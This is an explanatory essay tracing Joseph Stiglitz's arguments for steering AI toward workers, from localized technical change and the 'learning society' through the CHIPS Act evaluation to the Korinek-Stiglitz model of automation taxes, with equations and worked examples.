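# The intellectual roots of Joseph Stiglitz's views on AI: localized technical change and the learning society

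## Localized technical change: the 1969 paper and the view it opposed

Joseph Stiglitz is an American economist at Columbia University who shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics. He argues that governments should influence which AI technologies companies develop, rather than only redistributing the gains afterwards. Economists call this steering, which means using taxes, subsidies, research funding or rules to change the direction of innovation.

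Stiglitz spoke and wrote about AI often in 2026. In March he told Fortune that unmanaged AI threatened to widen inequality, and he contrasted AI that displaces workers with "intelligence assisting", meaning tools that extend a person's abilities as a microscope extends eyesight (Gioino, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*, 2026). He added that the United States had no framework for managing the displacement (Gioino, *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI ‘reallocation’ era arrives*, 2026). On September 12 the Financial Times published his essay on his "progressive AI agenda" (Columbia Business School, *Joseph E. Stiglitz*). He discussed the same theme at a summit in New Delhi in November (Hindustan Times, *Progressive AI agenda required for a balance between winners, losers*, 2026). There he said that the United States could in principle tax the winners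 from AI, but that the money would not be redistributed across national borders (EconoTimes, *Stiglitz Questions AI Returns as Jaishankar Sets Out India’s Priorities*, 2026).

Retraining and taxes deal with technology that already exists. Stiglitz also argues, based on his own research, that markets may develop the wrong technology. "One can't just leave it to the market," he said in Scientific American's *Unregulated AI Will Worsen Inequality, Warns Nobel-Winning Economist Joseph Stiglitz*, calling this one of the results he had shown. That research runs from a short 1969 paper, through a 2014 book on the "learning society", to *Steering Technological Progress*, the model he published with the economist Anton Korinek in 2026.

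### Techniques and how they improve

A technique is one way of making a good, with its own mix of labor and machines. For example, a crew can dig a trench using twenty workers with shovels or one driver with an excavator, and there are other techniques in between.

Techniques get better partly because people use them. This is learning by doing, a rise in productivity that comes from experience in production rather than from research spending. Kenneth Arrow gave the idea its standard form in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He began with evidence from aircraft factories, where the labor needed for one more airframe was inversely proportional to the cube root of the number already built. Each doubling of cumulative output therefore cut the labor per airframe by about a fifth.

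Some of the benefit of a firm's learning goes to others who did not pay for it, because workers change jobs and rivals take products apart to see how they work. This benefit is called a knowledge spillover. In Arrow's model, later investors learn something from each investment, but the market does not reward the investing firm for what they learn, so competitive firms invest less than would be best for society.

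Arrow's argument concerns how much learning takes place but doesn't address which techniques that learning improves. In the 1960s, most growth economists thought it improved all of them.

### The older view

The standard model described an economy's technology with one curve. Let k be the amount of capital per worker and y the output per worker. Then

y = A · f(k)

where f gives the output available from each mix of capital and labor, and A is the state of technology. When A rises by 10%, output rises by 10% at every value of k. Economists call progress of this form Hicks neutral, after John Hicks. Growth theorists more often used a variant named after Roy Harrod, in which progress works as if each worker had become several workers, but that too raises productivity across the whole curve.

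The assumption that progress is general holds for much useful knowledge. Better lighting, cheaper freight and sound bookkeeping help both the crew with shovels and the crew with the excavator. The assumption also lets an economist measure technology with a single number and study how fast knowledge grows separately from which technique is cheapest at today's prices. If progress is general, a firm can use whatever technique is cheapest now and switch when wages change, without being put at a disadvantage by its past choices. A government then has no reason to care which technique firms use, because progress will improve the alternatives too.

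### What Atkinson and Stiglitz proposed

Stiglitz and the British economist Anthony Atkinson challenged this assumption in *A New View of Technological Change*, a six-page article in the Economic Journal in 1969. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives the fullest modern account of the article in a reassessment that appeared as a working paper in 2014 and in the Economic Journal in 2015.

Atkinson and Stiglitz treated the smooth curve as a set of separate techniques and asked which of them an improvement affects. As Acemoglu (2014) explains in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, they thought it more plausible that progress improves the technique in use, and perhaps some with a similar ratio of capital to labor, than that it improves every technique, used or not. This is localized technical change, and in the notation above it replaces the single number A with A(k), which has its own value for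 each technique.

In Acemoglu's account, an economy starts with capital per worker at some level k₀, and experience raises productivity at k₀ and nearby levels. The economy then saves, accumulates machines and moves to a higher level k₁, where learning starts again. Techniques that use still more capital may become more productive in both rounds, depending on how far the spillovers reach. Techniques far from both levels do not improve. The techniques an economy uses today therefore affect the options it has later.

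Atkinson and Stiglitz connected localized technical change mainly with learning by doing, but they saw that it also changes research policy. Under the older view, a government or firm had to decide how much research to pay for. If the resulting knowledge applies to only one process, it must also answer the question Atkinson and Stiglitz posed: "which technique should we improve?" This question is the part of the 1969 article closest to Stiglitz's present argument about AI, though they only raised it. Acemoglu points out that they offered no detailed model of where localized progress comes from and never tried to show how research by profit-seeking firms would produce it.

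Localized technical change has two consequences that matter for later debates. If productivity rises only at some ratios of capital to labor, progress also changes the value of an extra machine or worker, and with it the division of income between owners and workers. Acemoglu notes that Atkinson and Stiglitz did not stress this. They did mention the second consequence, which concerns poor countries. Rich countries improve the capital-intensive methods they use, such as farming with tractors and mechanical harvesters, and those improvements may do little for a country whose farms have few machines.

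### An invented example

Suppose a workshop makes one unit of a good each year and can choose between two techniques. The hand technique needs 8 workers and 2 machines, and the machine technique needs 3 workers and 8 machines. A worker and a machine each cost 1 a year, so the hand technique costs 10 and the machine technique costs 11. The workshop chooses the hand technique, and experience reduces both the labor and the machines it needs by 5% a year. After six years, wages double.

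| Situation | Hand technique | Machine technique | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, wage of 1 | 10 | 11 | Hand |
| Wage of 2, no progress at all | 18 | 14 | Machine |
| Wage of 2, after six years of localized progress | 13.2 | 14 | Hand |
| Wage of 2, after six years of general progress | 13.2 | 10.3 | Machine |

The workshop switches to machines under general progress, just as it would have with no progress at all, but keeps its existing method under localized progress. At the start, a wage above 1.2 would have made machines cheaper. General progress doesn't change that threshold, because it reduces the cost of both methods by the same proportion. Six years of localized progress raise it to almost 2.3.

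Staying makes sense in the sixth year, since 13.2 is less than 14, but the workshop has lost by not choosing machines at the start. Had it done so and learned at the same rate, it would have paid about 5.3 more in total over the six years and would now be producing for 10.3. Ignoring interest, it would recover the extra cost after two years at the higher wage. A firm that foresaw the wage rise might make that investment without help if it kept all its learning to itself, but probably would not if rivals could copy the improved machine technique for free. This knowledge spillover creates a possible case for policy.

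In the extreme case, called lock-in, an early lead reinforces itself and the rival technique never gets the practice that would make it competitive. The example shows only mild lock-in, because a large enough wage rise would still make the workshop abandon the hand technique. Even this mild lock-in would disappear if the machine technique had gained just 1% a year, a fifth of the main effect, from the workshop's experience with the hand technique. The machine technique would then cost slightly less than 13.2, and the workshop would switch.

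The logic does not favor workers either. If a workshop starts with machines, its experience with them is a reason to keep them when wages fall. Localized change gives a reason why an economy continues in a direction once it has taken it, but does not show whether that direction was a good one.

Stiglitz returned to the subject in a 1987 chapter, *Learning to Learn, Localized Learning and Technological Progress*, which links the 1969 article to the 2014 book. He added that people and firms get better at learning with practice. This makes the initial choice of activity more important, because an activity that teaches little may also leave a firm worse at learning anything else.

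### Three theories of direction, and where they disagree

It is easy to credit Atkinson and Stiglitz with ideas from two other economic theories of why innovation takes one direction rather than another.

Induced innovation is the older one. Hicks wrote in 1932 that when a factor of production, such as labor, becomes relatively expensive, this spurs inventions that economize on it. Charles Kennedy turned the thought into a model in 1964. In models of his type, firms face a trade-off: the faster they improve the productivity of labor, the slower they can improve the productivity of the other factor, say capital. They choose the combination that reduces costs fastest at the moment. If capital takes a share s of income, the gain from any combination is

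(1 − s) × growth in labor's productivity + s × growth in capital's productivity

so a factor with a larger share attracts more innovation. Acemoglu repeats an objection that Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus had raised earlier. Why would a firm maximize the current rate of cost reduction, when what it wants is profit over time? Put profit into the model and it breaks down. Doubling labor, capital and technology together more than doubles output, and with returns like that a competitive firm has no sensible best choice.

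The theory of directed technical change, which Acemoglu did much to develop from 1998, avoids the problem by separating inventors from producers. Inventors hold a temporary monopoly on each new machine and work on whatever they expect to be most profitable. Producers take the available machines as given.

The theories often agree, and all can explain why technology from rich countries suits poor countries badly, but they differ on what happens when skilled workers become scarce. Under localized learning, fewer people practice the skilled techniques, so those techniques improve more slowly. Under induced innovation or directed technical change, the outcome depends on how easily unskilled workers can replace skilled ones. Where they are poor substitutes, scarcity draws more effort into raising what each skilled worker can produce, the opposite of what localized learning implies. Acemoglu judges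 that induced innovation comes closest to the right answer, which would make the mechanism in the 1969 article the least accurate on this question.

The two theories also differ on the effects of trade. Countries that trade tend to specialize, and if they learn only from what they do, their technologies must drift apart. Under directed technical change, whether this happens depends on patents. Where poor countries enforce them, inventors can earn money there and have a reason to design machines that suit those countries. In the localized account, patents don't prevent the divergence, because experience accumulates in the same places whatever the patent law. The localized account also allows technologies in the United States and Europe to diverge if their institutions lead firms to use different amounts of labor, which models of directed technical change do not generally predict.

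The last application is the closest to AI. People who doubt that machines cause lasting unemployment point out that employment has grown through 200 years of disruptive technology. Acemoglu replies that if progress used to improve techniques that raised the demand for labor, and now improves techniques that do not, past job growth is not a reliable basis for predicting the future. The idea of localized change makes this argument coherent, but it is not evidence that such a shift has happened.

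Acemoglu's main criticism of the 1969 approach is that it relies on learning by doing, although companies and governments spend large sums on deliberate research. This is a strong objection in the case of AI, because laboratories choose their research targets. Stiglitz's interests also extended beyond the 1969 article. In *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change* (2006), he took up the central question of the induced-innovation literature, whether progress augments labor or capital. His views on AI could have come from this work as easily as from localized learning.

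### How long does an early lead last?

In the workshop example, a modest spillover between techniques was enough to undo the persistence. The practical importance of localized change therefore depends on how much knowledge spreads from one technique to another. Eric Donald, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, estimated these spillovers for clean and fossil-fuel technology in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (2025).

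Earlier models of green innovation assumed that knowledge stays within each technology. On that assumption, a century of investment gives fossil fuels a large market, which attracts more research and widens their lead over clean technologies. Policy then achieves almost nothing unless it delivers a "big push". Donald objects that clean technologies have seldom started from scratch. Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by replacing the engine of a conventional car with batteries, and the inventors of the modern solar cell drew on earlier research into semiconductors.

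In his model, scientists go where research pays best, and three things determine that: subsidies, the size of the market, and how productive research is in each field. Market size favors the leader. Spillovers favor the laggard, because it has more to borrow. In the simplest version, with one clean and one dirty technology, lock-in occurs when

Φ < η(1 − α)(σ − 1)

The left side, Φ, measures spillovers. It is roughly the percentage by which clean research becomes more productive relative to dirty research for each 1% by which dirty technology leads. The right side measures the pull of the market, where σ is how easily buyers substitute one good for the other, α is the share of inputs such as fuel in production costs, and η is how much additional innovation additional scientists produce. With invented values of 3 for σ and 0.5 for both α and η, the right side equals 0.5, so the economy escapes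 lock-in if Φ exceeds 0.5.

Donald used citations between US patents as a proxy for the flow of knowledge, and checked that the resulting network predicts where innovation increases. He then applied the model to transport and electricity generation in the United States. In both sectors, spillovers were large enough to prevent lock-in. Without these spillovers, the model implies that fossil-fuel technology would have become more entrenched during the 2010s, but clean technology actually gained market share.

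Escape from lock-in can be slow. Donald simulated a carbon price of $51 together with a subsidy for clean innovation equivalent to a 30% tax credit. In the long run, the quality of clean technology relative to dirty rose by 92.3% in transport and 98.5% in electricity. But the half-lives, the time needed to cover half the distance to the new position, were 83 and 97 years respectively. Strong spillovers would speed up the change but also keep the losing technology competitive, so a policy cannot bring change that is both fast and large.

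The best policy also involves smaller clean subsidies than the earlier models suggested. Donald states subsidies as a percentage of the gap between private and social returns common to all innovation. Without spillovers, clean subsidies should start at 347.5% of that gap in transport and 210.4% in electricity, then decline over a century. With spillovers, and with carbon priced at its full social cost, they should average 38.4% in transport and 66% in electricity over the first century. Cutting the carbon price to a tenth of that cost adds about 20 to 30 percentage points.

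This counts against the strong form of the lock-in argument, but less so against Atkinson and Stiglitz, who allowed for gains at neighboring techniques. Donald in effect found that these gains reach more techniques than others had assumed. His result on learning by doing supports Atkinson and Stiglitz. When he added it to the model, it had exactly the same effect as making the two goods easier for buyers to substitute, which strengthens the leading technology and makes lock-in more likely. Experience alone therefore does not help a lagging technology catch up, although many accounts of cheap solar power suggest that it does.

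Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research on green innovation in *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* and reported path dependence in firms' choices between green and dirty innovation. This need not contradict Donald, since individual firms may stay with what they know while knowledge still passes between them and newcomers. Even a lead with a half-life of 83 years, about two working lives, is effectively permanent for a worker whose job depends on which technology wins.

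Donald's estimates are for cars and power stations. Applying the same inequality to AI would require separate estimates, which could push in opposite directions. Software that assists an employee and software that replaces one often run on the same underlying model, which suggests large spillovers and a weak form of lock-in. But they also compete for much of the same work, and an early lead is harder to overturn when the technologies are close substitutes.

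## The learning society: the case for industrial policy and its critics

Knowledge spillovers help a lagging technology catch up, but as Arrow showed, they also discourage firms from investing in learning. Stiglitz and his Columbia colleague Bruce Greenwald argued that this weak incentive justifies industrial policy, meaning government measures to change which sectors or technologies an economy develops. They made the case first in a 2006 paper and then in *Creating a Learning Society* (2014), a book that began as lectures in Arrow's honor.

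### Why markets produce too little learning

Since Robert Solow's work in 1957, economists have credited most long-run growth to technical progress. Stiglitz (2017), in *Industrial Policy, Learning, and Development*, describes that progress as learning. In his view, poor countries lack knowledge as much as resources, and even in rich countries the best firms are far more productive than the rest. He holds that since about 1800, learning has raised living standards far more than better use of existing resources has.

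Much of what one firm learns is useful to others. Greenwald and Stiglitz (2013), in *The Industrial Policy Revolution I*, cite assembly lines and just-in-time production, which spread through many industries, and the Ohio Valley, where bicycles, cars and airplanes drew on some of the same know-how. They link this to the 1969 paper. Learning about one process also improves similar processes, including those used in very different industries. A lesson may therefore help a distant industry more than it helps another way of making the same product.

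A firm that pays to learn something often can't charge others for using what it learned. Suppose a farmer tests whether a new variety of coffee suits the local soil. The farmer bears the loss if the crop fails, but if it succeeds, the neighbors plant it too. Because the farmer can't patent the fact that coffee grows well there, too few farmers will run the test.

Keeping the knowledge inside one firm doesn't solve the problem, because the firm's falling costs would drive out its rivals, and as a monopolist it would restrict output and so learn less. A firm may also need to borrow so that it can sell at a loss while it learns, but lenders prefer collateral such as buildings, and the knowledge a firm hopes to gain cannot serve as collateral.

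Greenwald and Stiglitz work out the remedy in a model with two periods, in which work done in a sector now reduces its costs later. Other things equal, the best subsidy for a good is proportional to

δ × h

where δ is the weight society gives to future consumption, and h is the percentage by which 1% more labor now raises later productivity. The subsidy draws workers toward goods that teach more, at the expense of goods that buyers would otherwise have preferred. Society gives up some value today in exchange for faster growth.

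Learning by doing is not enough to justify such a policy in every country, as Stiglitz conceded in his 2012 lecture *Creating a Learning Society*. One country might make computers, which become cheaper to produce with experience, while another grows rice, which does not. Consumers everywhere spend a fixed share of income on each. If the cost of a computer halves, competition halves its price, and the rice growers can buy twice as many for the same rice. They share fully in the gains without learning anything. The case for building industry in the rice-growing country therefore depends on learning that spreads from industry to the rest of its economy.

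### The two-sector model

Greenwald and Stiglitz put that kind of learning into a model of trade in *Helping Infant Economies Grow* (2006). In the model, a rich economy and a poor one can each produce industrial goods and farm or craft goods using only labor. The rich economy is better at both, but its lead is greater in industry.

This example of trade in the model uses invented numbers. The rich economy needs one hour to make a unit of either good, while the poor one needs two hours for a unit of food and five for an industrial good. The rich economy is so large that its costs set world prices, so one industrial good trades for one unit of food. The poor economy can spend five hours making an industrial good or two hours growing food to trade for one, so it grows food and has no industry. With technology fixed, free trade is its best policy, and it captures all the gains from the exchange.

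The model then adds growth. If Q_I is industrial output and Q_A is farm and craft output, productivity in both sectors grows at the rate

g = f(Q_I / (Q_I + Q_A)), where f(0) = 0

and f rises with industry's share. All progress begins in industry and spreads in full to the farms, but it doesn't cross the border. The poor economy, with no industry, stagnates. Nor does it gain from cheaper imports, as the rice growers did. Productivity in the rich economy rises equally in both sectors, so the price of industrial goods in terms of food never falls.

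Suppose the poor economy bans industrial imports. It must now spend five hours making goods it used to get through trade for two hours' work, which is an immediate loss. But it now has an industrial sector, so it begins to grow, and in time the growth outweighs the loss. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much faster the economy grows and how heavily it discounts the future.

Greenwald and Stiglitz give several reasons for seeing industry as the source of progress. A large factory can apply an improvement to many units of output, so it gains more from research than a small farm does. Industrial firms also last longer, which helps them preserve what they learn, and they cluster together, which helps knowledge spread. Farmers benefit when trained workers change jobs and when banks that developed to serve factories begin lending in the countryside. Factories are easier to tax than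 scattered farms, and the revenue can pay for schools and agricultural research.

The border matters because workers seldom cross it and languages differ. The argument requires only that farmers learn more from industry at home than from industry abroad. These claims are plausible, but the result depends on the size of f, and the paper contains no estimate of it.

### When protection pays

Suppose growth equals one tenth of industry's share of the economy. Protection raises that share from 10% to 30%, so growth rises from 1% to 3% a year, and it costs 5% of income at once. Income catches up with what it would have been when

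0.95 × e^(0.03t) = e^(0.01t)

which gives t of about 2.6 years. If spillovers are a tenth as strong, growth rises only from 0.1% to 0.3%, and catching up takes about 26 years.

| | Strong spillovers | Spillovers a tenth as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without protection | 1% | 0.1% |
| Growth with protection | 3% | 0.3% |
| Years until income catches up | 2.6 | 26 |
| Years until the country recovers its earlier losses | 5 | 50 |
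| Highest discount rate at which protection pays | 41% | 4.1% |

The last row assumes that the faster growth continues indefinitely. If spillovers are strong, protection is worthwhile at any discount rate a government is likely to use. If they are weak, it is a doubtful investment, because a government that discounted the future at 5% a year would lose by it. Strong spillovers reduced the need for large clean subsidies in Donald's work, but they strengthen the case for intervention here because the question is whether firms learn enough, rather than whether a lagging technology can recover.

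### Infant economies and infant industries

The older infant-industry argument is about a new industry that would become competitive if it could survive its early losses. Critics reply that governments cannot identify which industries will succeed, that protected industries never become competitive, and that an open subsidy is better than a tariff. A simpler objection is that if the industry will eventually be profitable, investors should be willing to cover its early losses. Stiglitz agrees that the argument depends on capital markets working badly.

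The infant-economy argument is the case for protecting a whole industrial sector because its learning spreads to the rest of the economy. Investors would not fund that learning even if capital markets were perfect, since much of the benefit goes to farmers and others who don't pay them for it. Protection can therefore be worthwhile even if the protected industry never becomes competitive. Critics once told South Korea that it would always be better at growing rice. Greenwald and Stiglitz answer that Korea did catch up in some industries, and that protection might have been worthwhile even if it hadn't caught up, because industry would have made its farms more productive.

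This leads them to recommend a uniform tariff on all industrial goods. The benefits come from industry as a whole, so a government doesn't need to choose among firms, and a broad tariff gives no single industry a special privilege to defend. They expect such a tariff to be partly self-limiting, because successful industries start to export and then favor free trade. In their basic model, however, both sectors improve equally, so the poor country's relative disadvantage in industry never changes and protection has to be permanent. The tariff can be self-limiting only if industry improves faster than farming, which requires spillovers to be incomplete.

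Greenwald and Stiglitz's historical evidence is thin. They point out that the European Economic Community, Japan, South Korea and the early United States all grew quickly behind fairly broad barriers. They also warn, correctly, that a correlation between trade and growth doesn't show that trade causes growth, but the same warning applies to protection and growth. In *The Industrial Policy Revolution I*, Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, and Célestin Monga observe that virtually no developing country that launched industrial policies just after the Second World War substantially narrowed its income gap with the United States. Lin and Monga support industrial policy, but blame these failures on governments that built heavy industries unsuited to countries with little capital. They want policy to follow a country's comparative advantage, whereas Greenwald and Stiglitz,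 in *Learning and Industrial Policy*, praise Korea for paying little attention to its existing advantage.

Stiglitz defines industrial policy to include the choice of technique as well as the choice of sector. In the 2012 lecture he objected that rich countries had directed much of their innovation toward saving labor, although many developing countries had more workers than jobs. In their work on Africa, Greenwald and Stiglitz add that where unemployment is high, the wage overstates what society gives up by employing someone, so governments should encourage labor-intensive technologies. Raising demand for less skilled workers also narrows inequality before taxes, which reduces the need for costly redistribution. These arguments are closer to Stiglitz's present position on AI than the infant-economy model is, and none of them depends on learning spillovers.

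### Patents and the flow of knowledge

Anyone who supports patents has already accepted some inefficiency today in exchange for faster innovation. Sharing an idea costs nothing once someone has had it, so restricting its use is wasteful. Governments grant patents anyway, because the prospect of a temporary monopoly encourages research.

Stiglitz doubts that patents always encourage innovation. Researchers build on earlier discoveries, so a patent that rewards one inventor can obstruct later ones. He also criticizes patent thickets, in which overlapping patents block further research, and companies that do research to extend their market power. In the 2012 lecture he suggested that the American patent system might slow innovation overall.

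Stiglitz and Greenwald do not want all knowledge to spread freely, because then nobody would pay to produce it. They make an exception for research that the government funds and gives away. Anyone can use the results, although the taxes that fund the research have their own costs.

Stiglitz considers strict patent rules especially harmful to developing countries, which grow mainly by adopting knowledge that exists elsewhere. The theory of directed technical change implies that strict rules can also help these countries by encouraging inventions suited to their needs. Both effects can be real. A country that needs existing medicines gains from weak patents, but strong patents may help one that needs new machines suited to its own farms.

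### The government-failure objection

When a market fails, a government may not do better. Officials may lack the information to choose well, and protected firms have a strong incentive to lobby for more protection. Economists call the resulting harm government failure.

Shantayanan Devarajan, then the World Bank's chief economist for the Middle East and North Africa, pressed this objection in *Learn to Grow* (2014), published in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*. He called the book a landmark and admired its theory, but was disappointed by its policy chapters. He wrote that the theory makes a solid case for intervention, and that the challenge is to intervene without repeating earlier failures, such as Africa's industrial policies before the 1990s. He found no guidance on how to do this beyond the advice that it depends on a country's circumstances. He preferred the advice of the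 economist Philippe Aghion, a commentator on the original lecture, to "experiment, and then make sure you can stop the intervention".

*Learning as an Emergent, Creative Process*, a review essay in the Review of Austrian Economics, objects to the theory itself. It argues that Stiglitz and Greenwald treat growth as impersonal and automatic, and so cannot explain how people create new products or discover new markets. The equation for g is open to this criticism because it makes growth follow from the size of industry, whatever the people in it do.

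Stiglitz's main reply to the charge of government failure, in the 2017 chapter, is that critics judge industrial policy by the wrong standard. They point to Solyndra, an American solar company that failed after receiving public support, and overlook the high average returns on public investment in technology, which is like judging an oil company by its dry wells. He argues that industrial policy should be judged by the performance of the whole economy, including benefits to firms outside the program.

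This follows from the theory, because if most of the benefit goes to others, a project's own accounts will understate its value. But the standard is very hard to apply, since nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without the policy. A government could defend almost any failed project by appealing to benefits it has not measured, so the reply makes measuring spillovers more important.

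Stiglitz also argues that governments can't avoid industrial policy. Bankruptcy law, tax rules and public spending all favor some sectors over others, and he regards financial deregulation as an industrial policy that banks wrote for themselves. He adds that governments learn by doing too, and that few economists would abolish a central bank because it had once made mistakes. To the complaint about picking winners, he and Greenwald reply that the task is to find spillovers. They say a government will estimate these imperfectly, but that it would certainly be wrong to assume there are none.

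He acknowledges that industrial policy has gone badly. In his account, Latin American countries protected industries that could survive only behind tariffs, which raised costs for firms that bought from them and encouraged corruption. His suggested safeguards include requiring firms to invest some of their own money, peer review, and sunset clauses, which end support on a fixed date unless the government renews it. Sunset clauses are close to what Aghion asked for. The chapter gives no evidence on how well these safeguards work, so it only partly answers Devarajan.

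### The CHIPS Act study

Stiglitz has since helped to evaluate an actual industrial policy, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52.7 billion, mostly to expand semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) estimated the Act's early effect on jobs in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*. Brookings posted the final version of the paper in June 2026.

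Erten and colleagues first compared 149 counties that already had semiconductor facilities with 752 that had other high-tech employment but no such facilities. Within the 149, they then compared the 83 counties that had a fabrication plant, where chips are physically made, with the 66 that did not. In both comparisons, they used data from 2015 to early 2025 to measure how employment changed in the first group relative to the second. Their preferred method weights the comparison counties so that their earlier trend matches that of the counties expected to benefit. They counted the policy as starting in June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the act.

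| | Chip-industry counties vs. other high-tech counties | Counties with a fabrication plant vs. other chip-industry counties |
|---|---|---|
| Extra semiconductor jobs per county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| Extra construction jobs per county | 136 | 203 |
| Extra semiconductor jobs nationally | 16,390 | 14,940 |

They estimate the total effect at 30,000 to 45,000 jobs when construction and supplier industries are included, but acknowledge that the construction jobs may be temporary. They found little evidence of an effect on county GDP and mixed results for total county employment.

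Two economists criticized the study in comments published with it. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties had almost no semiconductor workers, never more than 3,000 in total. Subtracting their change therefore removes almost nothing, and the estimate is essentially the average rise in counties that already had the industry. He still thought it plausible that semiconductor employment had grown unusually fast, but he doubted that the act was the only reason. Most of the growth came before the act became law, during a worldwide chip shortage, and employment in Germany followed a similar path on one reading of the data.

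Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, about half a year before hiring jumped, and that semiconductor stocks rose just after the forerunner bill reached the Senate. They argue that firms hired because they expected support. That is possible, but the study would then measure a response to expected funding, since the government finalized its first major awards only in November 2024. Pinelopi Goldberg, the other commentator, noted that national semiconductor employment had lost almost all of its gains by February 2025.

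The study does not measure learning spillovers. Its figures for supplier industries are job counts, and a supplier can hire people to fill extra orders without learning anything. Erten and colleagues say that learning within subsidized firms, and its spread to others, may matter more for workers in the long run than short-term job creation. Testing that would require productivity data on unsubsidized firms that do business with subsidized ones or hire their former employees.

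Even good evidence of that kind would not settle the case for the 2006 proposal, because most of the CHIPS money was for grants to firms that officials selected. Greenwald and Stiglitz recommended broad protection partly so that officials would not have to choose.

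## Steering AI toward workers: the model Stiglitz built with Anton Korinek

Greenwald and Stiglitz want industrial policy to make an economy more productive. In later work with Korinek, who teaches at the University of Virginia, Stiglitz instead considers a government that accepts slightly less output in return for higher wages.

### Why not just compensate the losers?

Korinek and Stiglitz's collaboration began with redistribution. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), they expected AI to replace more labor than it assisted, and they studied the extreme case of a machine that does exactly what a worker does. Adding one such machine raises output by whatever the machine produces. It also makes labor less scarce, so wages fall, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labor loses. Because the owners did nothing to earn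 this gain, a government could in principle tax it to compensate workers without discouraging investment. But officials would have to separate old capital, whose owners receive the windfall, from new capital, which a tax would deter.

If transfers waste enough money, no feasible compensation will leave workers as well off as before, and it is rational for them to resist the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested steering innovation in this case as a "2nd-best device", one to use when the ideal remedy is out of reach. Their example was shortening patents, which lowers prices sooner and weakens the incentive to build machines that replace workers, but also slows innovation. They also warned that private innovation can shrink what society can achieve even when redistribution is free, but thought this would probably not apply to most innovation in AI. Their case for steering AI therefore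 rests mainly on the difficulty of redistribution.

The 2017 paper has no general rule for telling which technologies to favor. Korinek and Stiglitz gave one in *Steering Technological Progress*. The August 2020 draft has the basic model and a tax formula, and the August 2021 draft sets out results on automation, market power and the non-monetary value of work. By May 2025 they had added costly transfers, a tax on robots and the case in which labor loses its value. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the latest version in March 2026.

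### Three ways to choose a technology

A stands for the technology in use, for example the share of tasks that machines do. The basic model compares three ways of choosing A.

In the first case, a government can move income between people freely. It picks the technology that produces the most output from the available labor and capital (production efficiency), then divides that output as it likes.

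In the second, competitive firms in a free market choose the same technology as in the first. Each firm is too small to affect wages, so it takes them as given and seeks the most output from the inputs it pays for. Only the division of income differs, because people in the market earn according to the labor and capital they own.

The third way belongs to a constrained planner, an imagined government that cares about welfare but cannot freely transfer income between people. It can change incomes only by changing what labor and capital earn, so it chooses A to maximize

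W = Σᵢ θᵢ · uᵢ(w(A) · ℓᵢ)

The sum covers every person i. The labor and capital that person owns are ℓᵢ, and w(A) is what a unit of each earns under technology A, so w(A) · ℓᵢ is the person's income. The function uᵢ turns income into well-being, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person.

This planner departs from the most productive technology. The market chooses the technology that maximizes output, so a small move away from it barely reduces output, but even a small move affects pay. A planner who cares about how income is distributed will therefore almost always move at least slightly away from the market's choice.

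The argument is purely about distribution. The basic model contains no knowledge spillovers, and market production is efficient. A government that could redistribute at no cost would have no reason to steer technology. Korinek and Stiglitz place most real governments between the first and third cases.

### The tax formula

A constrained planner could lead firms to its preferred technology with a tax on A. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote the formula compactly in the 2025 version:

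τ = −Σₕ (∂wₕ/∂A) · Cov(uᵢ′, ℓᵢₕ)

τ is the tax on each unit of A, and a negative value is a subsidy. The sum covers each input h, such as labor or capital. ∂wₕ/∂A is the change in what a unit of that input earns when A rises by one unit, and ℓᵢₕ is how much of the input person i owns. uᵢ′ is the value of an extra dollar to person i, scaled so that the average is 1. Cov is the covariance across people, calculated with the planner's weights. It is positive if the people who own most of an input also value an extra dollar most.

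Suppose workers and owners of capital are equally numerous, and that there is one unit of labor and one of capital per person. An extra dollar is worth 1.4 to a worker and 0.6 to an owner, which makes the covariance 0.4 for labor and −0.4 for capital. A step in automation would raise payments to capital by 3 and reduce payments to labor by 2, so output would rise by 1. The planner values the change at 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 1.4, which is −1. The formula gives

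τ = −[3 × (−0.4) + (−2) × 0.4] = 2

A firm that would have gained 1 from the step now loses 1 by taking it, which is exactly the planner's valuation.

### Automating fewer tasks

In the automation model, production requires many tasks, and each task earns the same share of total income. Machines do a share A of them and workers do the rest. With K units of capital and L of labor, output is

F = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

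Machines do a share A of tasks and workers do the rest, so workers receive a share 1 − A of income. Output is highest when A equals capital's share of the combined supply of capital and labor, K/(K + L). With K = 0.4 and L = 0.6, the market therefore automates 40% of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers earn | Owners earn | Output lost per dollar owners give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
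| 40% (market) | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.400 | – |
| 35% | 0.99 | 0.647 | 0.348 | 10 cents |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.685 | 0.294 | 20 cents |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.730 | 0.183 | 40 cents |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.718 | 0.080 | 63 cents |

At 30% automation, workers earn 14% more than under the market, while output falls by only 2%. The tradeoff worsens as automation falls further, and below about 17% even workers lose, because their larger share of output no longer makes up for the drop in output.

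Korinek and Stiglitz prove that a planner would choose a level of automation between the market's level and the weight the planner puts on owners. If owners are a tenth of the population, everyone counts equally, and a 1% raise is worth the same to anyone, the planner automates about 24% of tasks. The planner favors workers only when they are the people who most need the income. If owners were half the population, they would be the poorer group in this example, and the same planner would automate more than the market does.

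A government can also lower A without holding back any machine, by supporting the invention of new tasks for people. Automating one task can also raise the value of another. If patients need both diagnosis and advice from doctors, cheap automated diagnosis may raise what doctors earn from advice. The formula for F leaves that effect out. It also holds the amount of capital fixed, so it doesn't account for any fall in investment when owners earn less.

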